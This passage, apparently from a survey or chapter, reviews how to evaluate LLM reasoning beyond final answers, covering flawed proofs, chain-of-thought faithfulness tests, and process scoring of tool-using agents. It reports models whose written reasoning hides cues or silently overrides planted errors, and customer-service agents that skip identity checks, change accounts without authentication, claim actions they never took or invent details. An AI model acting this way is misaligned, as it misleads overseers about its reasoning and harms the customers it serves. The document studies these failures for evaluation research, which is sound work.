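Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, scored both answers and arguments on the same problems. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems, each with a short answer. A much easier problem of the same type asks for the largest *C* such that *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) for all positive *a* and *b*. A solver tries *a* = *b* = 1 and finds *C* can't be more than 2. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 the limit is 2.5, so the solver answers 2. This is correct, but the solver has shown only that no larger number works. To show that 2 works for every pair, the solver needs an argument such as (√*a* − √*b*)² ≥ 0, which expands to *a* + *b* ≥ 2√(*ab*).

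One judge model checks the answer. Four others look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified rounding and miscalculations. A solution counts as sound only if it passes all five. Averaged over 29 models, 43.0% of solutions had the right answer and 5.0% were sound. Every sound solution also has the right answer, so the conditional rate follows:

share of right answers with a flaw = 1 − sound / right = 1 − 5.0 / 43.0 ≈ 88%

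The share of right answers with flawed solutions varies a lot between models. Grok 3 mini had the most right answers (71.5%), but only 6.0% of its solutions were sound, so about 92% of its right answers had flawed solutions. o3 had 37.0% right answers and 21.0% sound solutions, so the share was about 43%. Anyone choosing a model by its answers alone would have picked Grok 3 mini, even though o3 had the highest percentage of sound solutions.

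The 88% depends on a strict standard. Judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of all solutions but miscalculations in only 6.8%, so most of the flaws were missing support rather than false statements. The judges also make mistakes. Three agreed with human labels at least 91% of the time, but the one that checks for miscalculations agreed only 71% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The reasoning models were limited to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution, which seems to have lowered some of their scores considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of the answers right under that limit, yet in a separate test on 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions were sound.

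Zheng, Zhai and colleagues found a far lower rate. Besides using the human rubric described earlier, they automatically scored 2,100 traces from 14 models on their 150 problems. Of the 996 traces with a right final answer, 66 (6.63%) scored 3 or less out of 10, and the researchers call these "lucky guesses".

The automatic score starts at 10 times the share of steps that a judge model accepts. It then loses up to 3 points if the trace is longer or shorter than the reference solution, and up to 5 for an early first error. A trace with no rejected steps can't score below 7, so each of the 66 contains at least one rejected step. But a ten-step trace whose only error is in the first step can score as little as 9 − 5 − 3 = 1, while a trace of the expected length with errors only near the end can stay well above 3. The 6.63% is therefore neither the share of right answers with a flawed step nor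 the share that came from luck.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, report the conditional rate directly. They studied agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times per question. Their measure is

P(at least one flawed step | right final answer)

and it covers every step except the last, in which the agent gives its answer. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and compared five systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024:

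| System | Right answers | Share with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% |
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% |
| StepSearch | 457 | 33.0% |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% |
| PRO-Step trained on outcomes only | 447 | 40.3% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of PRO-Step, which learned from the same attempts with the same settings. Only the full version used step grades to decide which attempts to imitate. The full version gave more right answers, and fewer of them had a flawed step. However, the model that labelled steps for training also graded the test, so PRO-Step may partly have learned to produce steps that this model rates highly.

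The grading was also strict. The grader's instructions made "bad" the default verdict and applied it to steps that add no information and to searches that return irrelevant documents. An agent might write a sensible query, get a useless page, rephrase the query and find the answer, and its run would still count as flawed. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade about 500 steps. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two graders' agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for pure reasoning steps. The measure leaves out the answer steps, where the graders agreed most.

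The three results (88%, 6.63% and 22–40%) can't be ranked because they count different things. IneqMath counts any gap in a solution that should amount to a proof, the 6.63% figure includes only very low scores on a composite scale, and PRO-Step's measure counts a single unhelpful search. The models, tasks and graders also differ.

How often right answers come with wrong steps also depends on the length of the trace. Suppose a grader rejects each step with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. A five-step trace then has a 14% chance of at least one rejected step (1 − 0.97<sup>5</sup>), and a 50-step trace has a 78% chance. A model that checks its work at length can therefore look worse by this measure than one that writes only five steps.

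### Errors that never reach the answer

Recent reasoning models write very long traces. On AIME problems, QwQ-32B's traces averaged about 456 sentence-sized pieces. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to split each trace into such pieces, link each piece to the earlier ones it draws on, and flag errors. They worked out which errors matter to a trace's answer by following the links forward from each error to see whether they lead to the final answer.

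The researchers applied this to three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) on AIME and on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On average, 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right.

Each of these figures is an average of six percentages, one for each model on each test, so the 61 errors that GPT-oss made on AIME count as much as QwQ's 3,398 on GPQA. When all 8,134 errors are pooled, 82.8% are unconnected to the answer, 11.2% lead to a wrong answer and 6.0% lead to a right one. Lee and colleagues also report that 32.8% of the errors connected to an answer still ended in a right one. The pooled figure is 489 out of 1,403, or 34.9%. All of these percentages are shares of errors, not of right answers, so the 6.0% can't be compared with the 6.63% from the previous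 study.

The main finding held up well when Lee and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5.1, to annotate DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The share of errors unconnected to the final answer barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. The smaller shares are much less certain. Errors that contributed to a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and errors that led to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Of 153 flagged errors that the researchers inspected, 94 were clearly wrong, 29 were somewhat wrong and 30 were not errors.

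They also read 30 of the unconnected errors. In 12 cases the model had switched to another strategy, and in 10 it had corrected the error. Three errors belonged to assumptions that the model later rejected, and two were irrelevant facts. The last three were connected to the answer through links that the annotation had missed.

### Does a dropped error count against rationality?

A careful reasoner should catch errors while searching for a solution. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, treat problem solving as a process in which a solver must decide, under uncertainty, when to verify, branch or go back. In their account, a solver can fail by taking a wrong step or through "the inability to detect, correct, or recover from such choices". By that standard, the ten corrected errors count in the model's favour.

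Some evidence suggests that models' doubts are informative. In the ReasoningFlow traces, 78.1% of the steps that a model later endorsed were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it criticised. When models explicitly replaced an earlier statement, the original was often already correct, but the changes helped on balance, raising the share of correct statements from 64% to 84%.

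The 12 changes of strategy are harder to judge. A model may abandon a line of reasoning because it has found the error, or because the algebra is getting messy. In the second case, the answer doesn't depend on the error, but the model deserves no credit for avoiding it. The three rejected assumptions may not be faults, since a proof by contradiction has to start from a false assumption.

It seems fair to excuse errors that a model catches and count those that its answer depends on. This works for written reasoning, where a bad idea only wastes time. It works less well for agents that take actions, because an agent may notice that it emailed the wrong customer only after the customer has received the email.

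### When the answer is a good enough proxy

Final answers are easy to check, with little room for dispute. Luong and colleagues' automatic answer grader agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions to IMO-Bench problems. Graders of arguments can be far less reliable. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a verified solution for each USAMO problem, and it awarded its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42. Human experts had given them 0.9. An accurate answer score can be more informative than a step score that inaccurate.

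Models also tend to reason better when their final answers are right. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) compares models' reasoning with expert solutions to 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems that combine text and images. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning scored an average of 42.86 out of 100 when its final answer was right and 35.33 when it was wrong. For GPT-5.4 paired with an image generator, the averages were 78.41 and 68.81. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, because reasoning that ends in a wrong answer also departs from the expert solution. The pattern still supports using answers to compare average reasoning quality over many problems, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any single right answer has a sound argument behind it.

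How well the answer reflects the argument depends partly on how many answers are possible, because a wrong calculation is more likely to reach the right answer when there are few options. Lee and colleagues also analysed Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 3 of the 55 errors connected to an answer ended in a right one. On GPQA, where the model picks from a short list of options, 102 of 267 did.

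A right answer is therefore fairly good evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is new and the answer is hard to guess or spot from a few examples. The IneqMath problems were new, but trying a few values can often suggest the answer. Even when right answers are good evidence of sound reasoning, a wrong answer can follow mostly sound work. On one USAMO problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition but gave "2" as its final answer, so an answer check would have given it no credit.

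The purpose of the answer matters too. An engineer who needs the constant in *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) may reasonably be satisfied with testing the value 2 on a million random pairs, but a mathematician who wants to use the inequality in a proof needs the argument for it.

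## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A trace can be valid without being faithful, because the model may have recalled its answer and then written a sound argument for it. An invalid trace can still be faithful if the model used the bad argument to reach its answer.

The problem of Ana's change, in which she buys four £3 pens with a £20 note, shows the possible combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
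|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model works out 4 × 3 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8, and answers £8 because of that calculation. | The model remembers the answer £8, then writes the same correct calculation. |
| Invalid | The model writes 4 × 3 = 14, subtracts 14 from 20 and answers £6. | The model remembers £8, writes 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 8, and answers £8. |

The two models in the top row write the same words and give the same answer, so nobody can tell them apart by reading their output. The faithful but invalid trace is useful because a developer who corrects the multiplication will also correct the answer.

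Real traces may combine both faults. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions in which models took plainly illogical shortcuts, then asked the same models to grade those solutions in a new session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step as illogical in all 13 of its solutions where people had confirmed such an error. This suggests it could recognise the bad steps and may not have relied on them. But it also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, which weakens this evidence.

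### Editing the trace

If a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. An examiner can test this as follows:

1. Run the model on a question and save its trace and answer.
2. Edit the trace by cutting it short, inserting an error, removing a step or paraphrasing it.
3. Give the model the question with the edited trace, let it continue if the edit calls for that, and ask for an answer.
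4. Repeat this for many questions and count how often the answer differs from the original.

What the count shows depends on the edit:

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The missing steps mattered. | The model could already give this answer without them. |
| Insert an error | The model used the altered step, most clearly if it gives the answer that the error implies. | The model ignored the step, or noticed the error and corrected it. |
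| Remove a step | The model needed the step. | The step was redundant, or the model filled the gap. |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording mattered, or the paraphrase altered the meaning. | The wording didn't matter, and perhaps the whole trace didn't. |

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran most of these tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). One question asked what percentage of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The model correctly took 24% of 30% and answered 7.2%. The researchers then had another model change 24% to 20% in one sentence of this reasoning, and let the first model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the altered step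 had clearly influenced the answer.

The model relied on its traces much more on some tasks than on others. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly with or without a trace, whereas a trace raised its accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%. But greater reliance on the trace didn't always mean a larger gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, the traces influenced the answers more than on any task except AQuA but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

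Paraphrasing the traces barely affected accuracy, and replacing them with rows of dots gave no improvement over having no trace. The traces therefore seem to have improved accuracy through their content rather than their exact wording or the extra computing time.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a capable model can often predict the answer without written reasoning. An examiner should therefore use problems that the model can't solve without it, because an unchanged answer to an easy question reveals little.

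These results come from models that wrote about four sentences per trace. Inserted errors are harder to interpret in the long, self-correcting traces of recent reasoning models.

### When the model notices the error

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of four open models and let the models continue. They compared the conclusion of each trace with the answer the model gave afterwards.

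On school-level problems, the small model Qwen3-4B openly recovered from the error in 42.7% of cases. In another 20.1%, its trace ended in a wrong conclusion but its answer was right. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, yet gave the right answer despite a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases. In one example, the trace concluded that the result was $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

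A test that counts only changed answers would not distinguish open corrections from silent ones. When the model corrects the error openly, a reader can see where it dropped the false value, so the trace can still be faithful. When the model corrects it silently, the written steps lead to $20 but the model answers $18, so the steps can't explain the answer.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or ignored the damaged traces. Silent corrections still occurred on newly written problems, and when the researchers hid the question so that the model had only the damaged trace. The models therefore seem able to detect and repair errors without writing this down. However, silent corrections were rare in unedited traces, at 1.9% or less for every model and test. The high rates came from traces in which someone had planted an obvious error, so they don't measure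 how often models make silent corrections in normal use.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tried to build this distinction into a score. They wrote plausible but flawed arguments for 7,186 items, from mathematics and code to legal questions, and placed them at the start of a model's reasoning. For a model to count as faithful, its reasoning and answer must agree in both the original and the edited run, unless the model explicitly identifies what it is rejecting. The planted argument must also change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer.

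Twelve open models failed this test on 49.7% of outputs, mostly because they changed position without explanation. Failures were most common in mathematics and code. But under a literal reading of the second condition, a model also fails if it spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer. A careful reasoner should do exactly that, so some of the failures may not be reasoning errors.

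Examiners can reduce the ambiguity by choosing edits with only one correct consequence. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes such edits to the step-by-step record of a running program. Suppose a program doubles *x* and returns the result. If the examiner changes *x* from 3 to 5 in the record, a model that relies on the record should answer 10. If it still answers 6, it has used something other than the edited record to get its answer.

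All these tests require access to the trace. Han and colleagues found closed models hard to test because their developers often block edits to the reasoning. When the researchers put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's text rather than their own reasoning.

### Cues that the model does not mention

Another kind of test changes the question instead of the trace, adding a cue such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the cue probably influenced it, and the examiner checks whether the trace mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that such cues systematically shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

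Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. According to Young's account of their results, when a cue changed the model's answer, it appeared in only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that included it.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a cue and then with each kind of cue. All the cues for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer after a cue in the text. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the cue's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted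 the rate only weakly.

These models look more open than those of 2025, but part of the difference comes from the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows how much the grader matters. On the same 10,276 traces, a keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding three judge models to review the traces that the search had missed raised it to 82.6%, well above Claude's 69.7%. The size of the disagreement depended on the cue:

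| Cue | Keywords and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

A trace may mention the professor without using the professor's view as a reason for the answer. The keyword search counts any mention, while Claude had to judge whether the argument depended on the cue. The choice of grader can also reverse rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keywords and three judges, but seventh with Claude. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same grader and similar cues.

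Every cue in Young's experiment pointed to a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether models acknowledge cues that point to the right one. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful cues but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, a right answer that came from a cue will usually look as if the model worked it out independently.

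### Does a faithful trace have to mention every cause?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's answer depends on many internal calculations, and any short account must leave some out. A trace may not mention the professor and still contain reasoning that helped produce the answer.

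To look for incomplete explanations, they run the model many times on the question with its cue. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* runs mentions the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of runs in which the model switched to the suggested answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If 2 of 20 such runs mention the cue, faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@10 is 76%.

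When the cue was a professor's opinion, the small model gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra runs made little difference for these three models when the cue was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the omissions in the professor test were due to incompleteness.

Faithful@k picks out the model's best runs, so a high score shows that the model can mention the cue, but not whether it did so in the one trace an examiner usually has. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would not produce a steady rise, and that the results differ too much between cues. Neither reply is convincing, because random mentions could produce both patterns. The measure can't fall as *k* grows, and a model that mentioned the cue at random in 10% of runs would score about 81% at *k* = 16. A cue that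 it almost never mentioned would give a nearly flat line.

Zaman and Srivastava's other experiment supports the objection better. They took traces that the model had written after seeing a cue and kept those that didn't mention it. They then attached these traces to the original question, without the cue. If such a trace raises the probability of the suggested answer from 10% to 40%, for example, the trace accounts for a rise of 30 points. They found this effect for all three small models on every task when the cue was a professor's opinion. The cue also had a direct effect when they added it to the question and kept the original trace.

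An examiner can therefore reasonably conclude that the model used the written argument in these traces, but that the argument doesn't fully explain the answer. If the model would have chosen A without the professor's opinion and chose B with it, the opinion decided the answer. Leaving that out of the trace is more serious than leaving out a routine calculation.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for hidden dependence between the steps themselves. They identify the earlier steps that logically support each later one, then measure how much each group of earlier steps helps the model to predict what comes next:

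unfaithful share = *D*<sub>1</sub> / (*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub>)

*D*<sub>2</sub> is the information from the supporting steps, and *D*<sub>1</sub> is the extra information from all the other steps. In Ana's problem, the subtraction should depend on the £12 and the £20. If an aside about the colour of the pens also affects the model's prediction of £8, that dependence adds to *D*<sub>1</sub>.

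Liu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after allowing for differences between models and tasks. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that traces are faithful. But the new measure takes the question as given and covers only dependence on earlier steps, so it can miss reliance on a cue in the question or on a remembered answer.

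### Levels of evidence

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful but don't see this as a reason to stop using them. They want researchers to measure and improve faithfulness, and they cite training methods that make answers depend more on the written steps. This seems sensible as long as nobody uses an untested trace as proof of how a model reasoned.

One paper's appendix sorts claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. At Level 0, a study reports only final answers and the settings that produced them. At Level 1, it also provides reasoning traces but doesn't test them. At Level 2, it measures the average share of valid steps per trace and the share of traces in which every step is valid.

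They recommend two additions where feasible. The intervention faithfulness rate measures how often editing an important step changes the answer as expected, averaged over the problems. The anytime profile shows the model's accuracy when its steps or tokens are limited, and should reveal whether it spends more steps on harder problems.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmarks have a generator of new problems, a standard checker, a fixed format for the steps, and full reporting of settings and limits. They would call a benchmark that can't support such checks a test of task performance rather than strong evidence of reasoning.

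Suppose an agent solves ten problems in five steps each, and the examiners make two edits to every trace. Their report might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right final answers | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Valid steps | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Traces with every step valid | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Edits that changed the answer as expected | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Accuracy after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps | 70%, 80%, 80%, 90%, 90% (average 82%) |

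The report reaches Level 2 and is much more informative than the score of 90%. Since only seven traces are fully valid, at least two of the nine right answers came with a flawed step. But the report would still reach Level 2 without the last two rows, so a study can reach that level without any evidence that the model used its steps.

The anytime profile is hard to interpret by itself. Nwadike and colleagues suggest averaging accuracy across the limits, which rewards a model for reaching right answers early. An agent that had memorized every answer would get a perfect average. The 70% accuracy after one step may mean that the problems were easy, that the agent had seen them before, or that it reasons efficiently.

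Examiners should also report open corrections separately, because the 40% doesn't show whether the agent corrected or ignored the 12 edits that didn't change the answer as expected. Suppose it openly identified and corrected 9 of them and gave no sign of noticing the other 3. It then responded visibly to 17 of the 20 edits, or 85%. If it had ignored all 12, the table would still show 40%.

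## Scoring the actions of agents that use tools

A reasoning trace is only text that a model writes, so an examiner has to test whether the model relied on it. Tool calls are firmer evidence of what an agent did. If a trajectory contains a call to a payment system and the system's confirmation, the money has moved, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. An examiner can also judge which tools the agent chose, what arguments it gave them (inputs such as an order number), how it used the results, and any lasting effects, such as a changed database or a sent email.

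### A correct refund without an identity check

Imagine an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Maya writes that her £40 kettle arrived broken, gives the order number, 1182, and asks for her money back. The shop refunds customers with voucher codes, and its policy tells the agent to confirm the customer's email address and postcode first. The agent takes four steps:

1. It looks up order 1182 and finds a £40 kettle, delivered nine days ago.
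2. It reads the returns policy, which allows refunds within 30 days.
3. It issues a £40 voucher for the order.
4. It sends Maya the code and tells her that this is her refund.

The agent never asked for the email address or postcode. Maya is the real customer, so the shop's database ends up exactly as it would after a proper refund. But a stranger who had read the order number off a discarded parcel would have received a voucher too.

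### Five ways to score the run

A common method is to compare the final database with the one a correct run would produce. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, does this and also searches the agent's messages for required facts. In one task, the agent succeeds if its only change to the database is to return the right item, with the refund going to the right card, and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look things up in any order. Maya's agent would pass this kind of check.

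*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) also checks for unwanted side effects. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks from shops, hotels, insurers and company help desks. An agent that refunded Maya but also changed another customer's order would fail. The benchmark would still miss a skipped identity check unless such checks leave a record in the database.

The checks themselves can be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that reported 12 defects in a benchmark whose creators and nine experts had already reviewed it. The creators confirmed all 12.

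An examiner can instead compare the run with a reference trajectory, an approved sequence of tool calls. If the reference begins with an identity check, the missing call is obvious. But reference trajectories have the same weakness as reference solutions. An agent might lose marks for harmlessly reading the returns policy before looking up the order. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in GTA, a benchmark that supplies one reference trajectory per request.

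Milestones are less rigid. The examiner lists results that the agent should reach along the way and reports the share it reached, called the progress rate. With four milestones (identity confirmed, order found, eligibility checked, voucher issued), Maya's agent scores 75% because it didn't confirm her identity. An agent that reaches the first three milestones but doesn't issue the voucher gets the same score, even though it is only unhelpful and Maya's agent is a security risk.

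*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul et al., 2026) scores an agent's conduct with checklists of yes-or-no questions and gives riskier steps more weight. On a question about Formula 1 results, GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance because it added up the points itself instead of using the required code tool. With equal weights it would have scored 92. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. The study covered only 20 tasks, but this example is enough to show that an agent can follow the required process more closely than another and still be less accurate.

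An examiner can use rules on permitted actions to detect skipped checks directly, by writing a rule such as "confirm identity before issuing a voucher" and searching the trajectory for violations. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) automates this with AgentPex, in which a language model extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions and judge models look for violations. The method misses mistakes that no written rule covers, and because rules can overlap, AgentPex sometimes penalises one mistake twice.

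Finally, a judge model can read the whole log and grade it. This is the most flexible method, but judges make the same kinds of errors as they do with written arguments, and the logs are long. GPT-4.1's Formula 1 run was over 400,000 tokens.

### TRACE and its bank of evidence

TRACE, the framework that Kim, Park and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the judge a tidier record and needs no reference trajectory. After each step, it records the tool the agent called, the input and the result in an evidence bank, which the judge uses to assess three qualities.

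Efficiency is the share of the evidence that the agent needed:

efficiency = entries needed to derive the final answer / all entries

The judge calculates an agent's efficiency after the run, and only if the answer was right. If the agent makes four calls and one of them repeats an earlier lookup, its efficiency is 75%.

TRACE checks for hallucination in the thought that the agent writes before each action. The judge flags a thought that doesn't follow from the entries already in the bank, and TRACE reports the share of steps flagged. If Maya's agent had written "the customer has proved who she is", the judge should flag it, because no entry supports it. TRACE also flags true facts that the model recalled from training instead of looking up.

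Adaptivity applies when a tool turns out to be unavailable. The agent passes if it acknowledges the failure in its next thought and chooses a sensible alternative as its next action.

To validate TRACE, Kim, Park and colleagues took GTA's human-written trajectories, added other valid orderings, and planted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and responses to failed tools. They then compared judges that used TRACE with the same judges reading the plain log. The table gives each judge's accuracy in per cent, first with the plain log and then with TRACE:

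| Judge model | Efficiency | Hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 |

The evidence bank helped most with efficiency. On a second dataset, which tested only efficiency, the smallest judge again gained a lot, but the four larger ones gained less than two points or lost slightly. On trajectories that were all correct and differed only in the order of their calls, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.7 with TRACE and 77.3 with an earlier method, PIPA. As with PRMBench, these results may not carry over from planted flaws to real mistakes.

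TRACE can distinguish between agents with similar final-answer scores. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both got about 53% of GTA's answers right, but after calling a tool that didn't work, GPT-4.1 adapted 81% of the time and o3-mini 63%.

When scoring efficiency in Maya's refund, a judge could count the identity check as waste, because the agent doesn't need her postcode to work out that the voucher for a £40 kettle should be £40. An agent that skipped the check might then score higher than one that followed the policy. TRACE measures whether an agent's reasoning fits its evidence, so an examiner still needs separate rules for steps meant to protect someone.

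### Successes that broke the rules

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on trajectories from the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Most of Claude's violations were minor, and the most common by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In seven cases, o4-mini committed a rarer, more serious violation by changing a customer's account without the required authentication, much as Maya's agent did.

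Some violations may be reasonable. Claude sometimes ignored an instruction to use a calculator and worked out sums such as $248 + $259 = $507 by itself. Sharma and colleagues ask whether that is a fault or a sensible shortcut. The answer was right, and the agent had all the information it needed. Maya's agent, by contrast, had no evidence of who she was and acted on an unsupported assumption. It failed information grounding, one of the four conditions of rationality, and would have failed it even if no policy had mentioned identity.

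In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested newer models on τ-bench and used the term "corrupt success" for a success that involves a violation. They counted a run as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. They used GPT-5 to judge the runs.

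| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi by the ordinary measure but lower when only clean successes counted. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and got the user's agreement but never made the tool call, while Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds.

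Human reviewers checked all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt successes and agreed with about 94% or more of the flags for each model. They reviewed only flagged runs, so the study doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have helped it rank first.

The six conditions carry equal weight, so a single unanswered question disqualifies a run, just as an unauthorised payment does. Rabanser and colleagues handle this better by giving each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and reporting severity separately from frequency. This would separate an agent that makes many trivial slips from one that rarely breaks a rule but does serious harm when it does.

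### Finding the step that failed

When several agents share a task, the visible failure may come long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose three agents are handling a refund. At step 3, one agent looks up order 1128 instead of 1182. At step 7, another issues a voucher for the wrong amount, and at step 9 the third tells the customer about it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the final symptom from the decisive step, and notes that more than one step may be decisive.

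Researchers also define the decisive step in different ways. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines it as the earliest critical error that caused the failure, which here is step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which no continuation could succeed. That is step 7, when the voucher is sent, if the second agent could still have noticed the wrong order number. Two methods may therefore identify different steps in the same log, with each correct under its own definition.

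*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. In a 30-step run divided equally among three agents, a random guess has a 3% chance of naming the right step and a 33% chance of naming the right agent. A method can therefore score well on agent accuracy but poorly on step accuracy.

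The data are still limited. One dataset that *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses has 184 failed runs, produced by two multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) makes the search for the failing step easier by narrowing it first to a subtask, then to an agent, then to a step. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a lightweight model that scores steps without writing text. On the Who&When benchmark, it found failing steps more accurately than methods based on large language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. All these methods start from a run that has failed, so they wouldn't examine Maya's refund.

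### Repeated runs

An agent that handles a refund properly today may fail at the same refund tomorrow. The measure pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.)

Agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. If every task succeeds 90% of the time, then

pass^8 = 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 43%

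If half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time, the average is still 90%, but

pass^8 = (1 + 0.8<sup>8</sup>) / 2 ≈ 58%

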